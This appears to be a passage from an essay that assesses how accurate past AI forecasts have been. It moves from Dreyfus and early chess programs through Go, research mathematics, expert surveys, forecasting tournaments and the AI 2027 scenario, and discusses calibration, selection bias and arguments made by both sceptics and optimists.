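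In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He also noted that a program by Newell, Simon and a colleague had lost to a ten-year-old in 1960. Both remarks described the state of the art, in order to mock the prediction that a computer would be champion by 1967. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, an MIT program, which AI researchers greatly enjoyed. The usual story is that he had made a similar mistake about chess by declaring that a computer would never play well, or never beat a ten-year-old, but his remarks were about the programs of 1965, and his loss did not refute them.

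Dreyfus also argued that a strong player sees at once which part of the board matters, while a program has to count through far too many possibilities. This implied that programs of that kind would run into a limit. Deep Blue succeeded without learning to see the board as Kasparov did, because it could count through the possibilities fast enough.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found Dreyfus's criticism "very prescient". They compared it with the optimistic plans for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, and concluded that anyone at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth experts more than Dreyfus. But Dreyfus predicted the next two decades of AI better. His weakest claims were that programs would never do things they could not yet do.

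### Go, "a decade away"

In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. In March 2014, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional with a four-stone head start. Coulom told Wired that beating a top player without one would take perhaps ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a top player, without a head start.

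Coulom's guess was a sensible extrapolation from the method he knew, but the field was about to change methods. His program, Crazy Stone, judged a position by playing out many partly random games from it. He had helped to invent this technique, which had brought rapid gains after 2006, but those gains were becoming harder to repeat. Within months of his guess, researchers showed that a deep neural network could predict experts' moves well, and DeepMind combined such networks with the search that Coulom had pioneered. A large company also put far more computing power into the problem than any hobbyist or university could.

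Later retellings have made the sceptics sound more certain than they were. In Boston Review, a mathematician describes an argument popular among colleagues: "they" said AI could never solve Go, AI did, and mathematics is a game too, so AI will solve mathematics. The mathematician rightly objects that what holds for one game need not hold for another, but refuting a bad argument for a forecast doesn't make the forecast false. In 2019 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, predicted a superhuman mathematician by 2029, and by 2026 that no longer looked too early.

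### Language models and research mathematics

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu would win if, by 2030, AI could produce on its own a number theory paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt staked $750 against $250. Litt presumably thought his chance of losing was below 25%, the point at which such a bet breaks even on average. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. The terms had not quite been met, but he expected them to be very soon.

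Litt has explained precisely where he went wrong. In 2025 the models had more mathematical knowledge than any person but did no good research. A person with that much knowledge would certainly have done some, so he concluded that the models lacked other abilities, which he expected to take a long time to develop. Some came much more easily than he had expected, and others were unnecessary because the models could compensate with superhuman strengths elsewhere. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which is still false.

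People who mocked the models' arithmetic made a similar mistake. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that only a few years ago people were laughing at language models that could not reliably multiply. A person who can't multiply is unlikely to prove new theorems, because people learn arithmetic first. A language model doesn't have to learn skills in that order, and it can use a calculator.

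According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear in mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were fully solved, another 27% were solved in special cases, and 42% had a complete proof that a computer had checked. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Even specialists were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought one result, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

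By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in six months by early December. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the highest total for a single year was four. The ranking depends on how often papers mention a problem, which is only a rough guide to importance, but a change of that size would show up in any reasonable ranking.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that show a general claim to be false) made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. These figures do not support one fallback argument from sceptics, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A better objection is that the model behind OpenAI's October release made progress on 9% of the about 4,000 problems it had attempted. Litt likewise says that AI's best work covers a small part of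 what mathematicians do.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "shell game" in which sceptics respond to each achievement by saying that nobody doubted it, then name another that would really impress them. Sometimes the next task is different, as choosing a good research question differs from answering one. But sceptics who never say in advance what would prove them wrong can't learn from the result. Litt had written down the task, the standard and the odds, so he could tell within 18 months that he had been wrong, and why.

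## What scored forecasts show about overconfidence

Unlike most predictions about AI, Litt's bet had stated odds. Stated odds let people check a forecaster's calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose someone gives 20 events a 90% chance each. If they are well calibrated, about 18 should happen. If only 12 happen, they are almost certainly overconfident, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 2,400 tries. Similarly, about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 80% ranges, and if only half do, the ranges are too narrow.

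Overconfidence is different from optimism, since a person who gives an event a 2% chance can be as overconfident as one who gives it 98%.

One missed date is weak evidence of overconfidence. A calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong one time in ten, and a date that marks when an event becomes more likely than not will pass without the event almost half the time. The calculation for the 20 events also assumes that they are independent, and forecasts about AI rarely are. Someone who underestimates the pace of progress will forecast too low for mathematics, coding and exams alike, so ten wrong forecasts may come from a single mistake.

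### Why failed predictions are easy to find

If 100 forecasters each give a different breakthrough a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and 20 of the breakthroughs arrive, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if newspapers leave out the probabilities and report that 100 experts expect a breakthrough, a writer collecting failed predictions in 2031 will find 80 of them, even though none of the forecasters made a mistake. People who predicted that nothing would happen will have been right 80 times, but hardly any of their predictions will have been recorded.

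The success rate of AI predictions depends on which ones are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, and only one of the five due by September had come true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions a year and grades them itself. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 (48%) as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Neither rate measures calibration, since a 48% success rate would be poor for near-certainties and excellent for long shots.

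Even careful collectors can miss cautious forecasts. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies forecasts of AI, notes that a well-known collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's. The project also found that surveys give dates for human-level AI roughly a decade later than voluntary public statements. One likely reason is that surveys reach people who would not have volunteered a prediction. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such biases make the typical published date too early by less than ten years.

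### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

The collection with the missing bet began with *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Of the 257 predictions it covers, all made since 1950, 95 implied a date for human-level AI, and 34 of those put it 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

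Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but that was a mistake. Katja Grace noticed that their published data had no column for expertise, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks therefore each appeared both as an expert and as a non-expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

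| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the 20-year horizon seems to come mainly from futurists and people who have chosen to work on general AI.

Armstrong and Sotala found the same pattern among 15 predictions that had already failed, and suspected that newer ones contained the same errors. This comparison is weak because the sample of failures could not include recent predictions with long horizons, whose dates had not yet passed in 2012.

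A forecast date that keeps moving back can also be rational. Suppose a breakthrough has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, however long people have already waited. The chance that it hasn't arrived after 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the median forecast is 20 years. If it hasn't arrived a decade later, the median is still 20 years away. This explanation becomes less plausible as the wait grows, because at 3.4% a year there is only a one-in-eight chance of waiting 60 years without the breakthrough.

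### How widespread the early hype was

Muehlhauser concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Most early AI papers contained no forecast of human-level AI, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Nearly three-quarters were right that it would not come by 1992, but more than half wrongly expected it by 2022. Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were, so their calibration is unknown.

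The statistician I. J. Good gave ranges for two of his AI forecasts, which makes the overconfidence easier to see, because both ranges were much too narrow. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, assuming that it came within a century. That put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1970 Good expected a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity in about 1994, give or take ten years.

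Muehlhauser also examined an edited version of Armstrong and Sotala's collection, with 65 predictions. Of these, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collectors found only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992. The collection therefore contains far fewer than 65 independent opinions, and hardly any from the years after the early hype.

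### What AI researchers have told surveys

A survey puts the same question to everyone, including people who would never have published a forecast. In 2016 a research team surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 answered. Several of the dates to which they gave a 50% chance can now be checked:

| Task | Median date | Result |
|---|---|---|
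| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not done by then |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | On time or early |
| Write an essay that would get a high grade in high school | 2026 | A few years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | About 25 years early |

The researchers were too optimistic about laundry and far too pessimistic about mathematics. But even the Putnam result doesn't prove they were overconfident, because if they thought success was equally likely in each year until it happened, a median of 34 years implies about a 17% chance of success within the first nine years.

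The same team later asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. One large revision like this is not a sign of bad forecasting, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. But in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. Repeated revisions in the same direction are more worrying, because forecasters who can guess which way their next revision will go should already have made it.

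Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. Adoption time may explain part of the gap, but a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues say that even with one definition, the framing of the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

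The effect can be far larger for small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a survey on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events to guide them, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

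One of the newest surveys comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050. Together, these figures imply a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and the date with an even chance is closer to 2057.

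The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record then was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts expected a best score of 33% by 2030 on a set of difficult programming problems. AI reached that score soon after that survey closed.

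*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a survey from August and September 2025 on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics with a prize of $1 million each. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. It happened about a year after the survey, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). If the experts had assumed the same chance each year, their 60% would have implied about 6% for the first year.

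Forecasts with stricter conditions are harder to grade. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, had a similar median of December 2035. But it requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, whereas Alpöge guided Claude. Only 17 people had answered, and together they gave about a 26% chance of an AI meeting these conditions before 2030, so an early success would not show that they were badly calibrated.

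### Tournaments and contests

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they did not expect a score of about 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022. Progress was slower than the forecasters predicted on another benchmark, which tested whether image-recognition models could resist attacks.

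A larger contest began in 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
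| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). On the olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, while an answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups were clearly too pessimistic about AI. But the four results are not independent tests, because faster progress in language models drove them all.

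The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

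Forecasts of 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI, half of whom expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030:

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
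| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

The forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters had seen older, lower starting scores, which may have lowered their estimates. Forecasters who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 did no better than the rest. The table gives medians, so it shows that the group as a whole had a good idea of the pace but doesn't show whether its individual members were well calibrated.

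### Cotra's forecast and "AI 2027"

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what the best 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she put a 60% chance on 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, she wrote that her forecast was much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once.

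Her January median was almost certainly too low, since the best models can reportedly finish a working week's tasks, or about 40 hours. Forty hours is the top of her range, and a calibrated forecaster should see one outcome in five land above that point. The "again" in her title, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, is stronger evidence of a problem than this one miss, because it means she had made the same error before. It may never be possible to score her revised forecast, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure such long horizons.

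*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI could take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become superintelligent. It includes many numbers that people can check. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities it measured had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

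By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, so the two grades are not strictly comparable. The scenario had imagined China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, and the group conceded that this did not seem to have happened. The forecasters graded themselves, though they published the predictions and the reasoning behind the results.

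The scenario was faster than some of its writers expected, so real progress falling behind it doesn't show that they were overconfident. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030, three years later than in the story. The group has also revised its dates in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the dates moved later during 2025, and that in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved the median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

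### Test scores and economic effects

Since 2021, AI forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, but they have overestimated some economic and social effects and underestimated others.

The 421 forecasters of 2025 expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the true figure, the fastest growth many of them had in mind, would have given only $19.2 billion. On the other hand, they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Public attention was also the biggest error in *AI 2027*.

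Revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because it may include what customers pay to try AI out. The AI Futures Project found that AI was speeding up research less than its scenario had implied, mainly because it had overestimated the speedup at the start. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. Forecasts that AI would soon replace radiologists or drive a million taxis were also far too early.

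Benchmarks have a record of past scores, so forecasters can extend the trend. Economic effects also depend on prices, regulation and how quickly people change the way they work, and there is much less data on those.

### "Past forecasts of rapid progress failed, so present ones will"

The first of this argument's three premises is that forecasts of rapid progress have generally failed. This is true of most early forecasts of human-level AI and many forecasts about robots and cars, but not of recent forecasts about what AI models can do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower progress. Company leaders had mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred.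 Todd judged that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

It also assumes that present forecasts rest on the same kind of evidence as the failed ones. Simon and Newell had only a handful of programs to go on in 1957. People who forecast benchmarks now have years of measurements, and they see results often enough to learn from their mistakes. Forecasts of human-level AI have improved less. They too can draw on measured trends, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts to check its calibration against. Nobody knows which benchmark score, if any, would amount to human-level AI, so the comparison with the 1950s is still partly fair.

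The last premise, that a long run of failures makes success unlikely soon, holds only as a starting estimate. Every forecast that something will happen for the first time fails until it happens. Every prediction that a powered aeroplane would fly by some date before 1903 was wrong, including any for 1902. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for cases with no other information, gives the chance of a first success within the next m years, after n years without one, as m/(n + m + 1). After 70 years of AI research since 1956, the chance for the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. Other evidence, such as a measured trend, is a reason to adjust that figure.

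### "Sceptics have kept being wrong, so they are wrong now"

The opposite argument has similar weaknesses. Sceptics have often been wrong about benchmarks and mathematics, but people who doubted the deadlines for robotaxis and AI-written code were right. Selection distorts this record too, because writers still quote the astrophysicist who thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, while nobody has listed everyone who doubted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis in 2020.

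"Sceptic" also covers people who make different claims. One may say that AI can never do something, another that it won't within ten years, and a third that it will, but without changing the economy much. If the first claim was about proving theorems, an AI proof of a famous theorem refutes it but does little to refute the third.

The argument also assumes that forecasters will keep making mistakes in the same direction, but they may learn. A group that has always guessed too low can raise its guesses, and should then be too high about as often as too low. The 2025 forecasters came close to this on benchmarks, but the expert panel did not, and Cotra's upward adjustment in January was still too small. This gives some reason to expect AI to beat the next round of benchmark forecasts as well.

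Most of the sceptics' recent wrong predictions were about mathematics, code and exams, where a computer or an answer key can check the result. There is less reason to expect them to be wrong about other kinds of task. Doubts about AI's judgment, or about how quickly it will change ordinary work, have been tested far less. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions whose answers are now known had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100.
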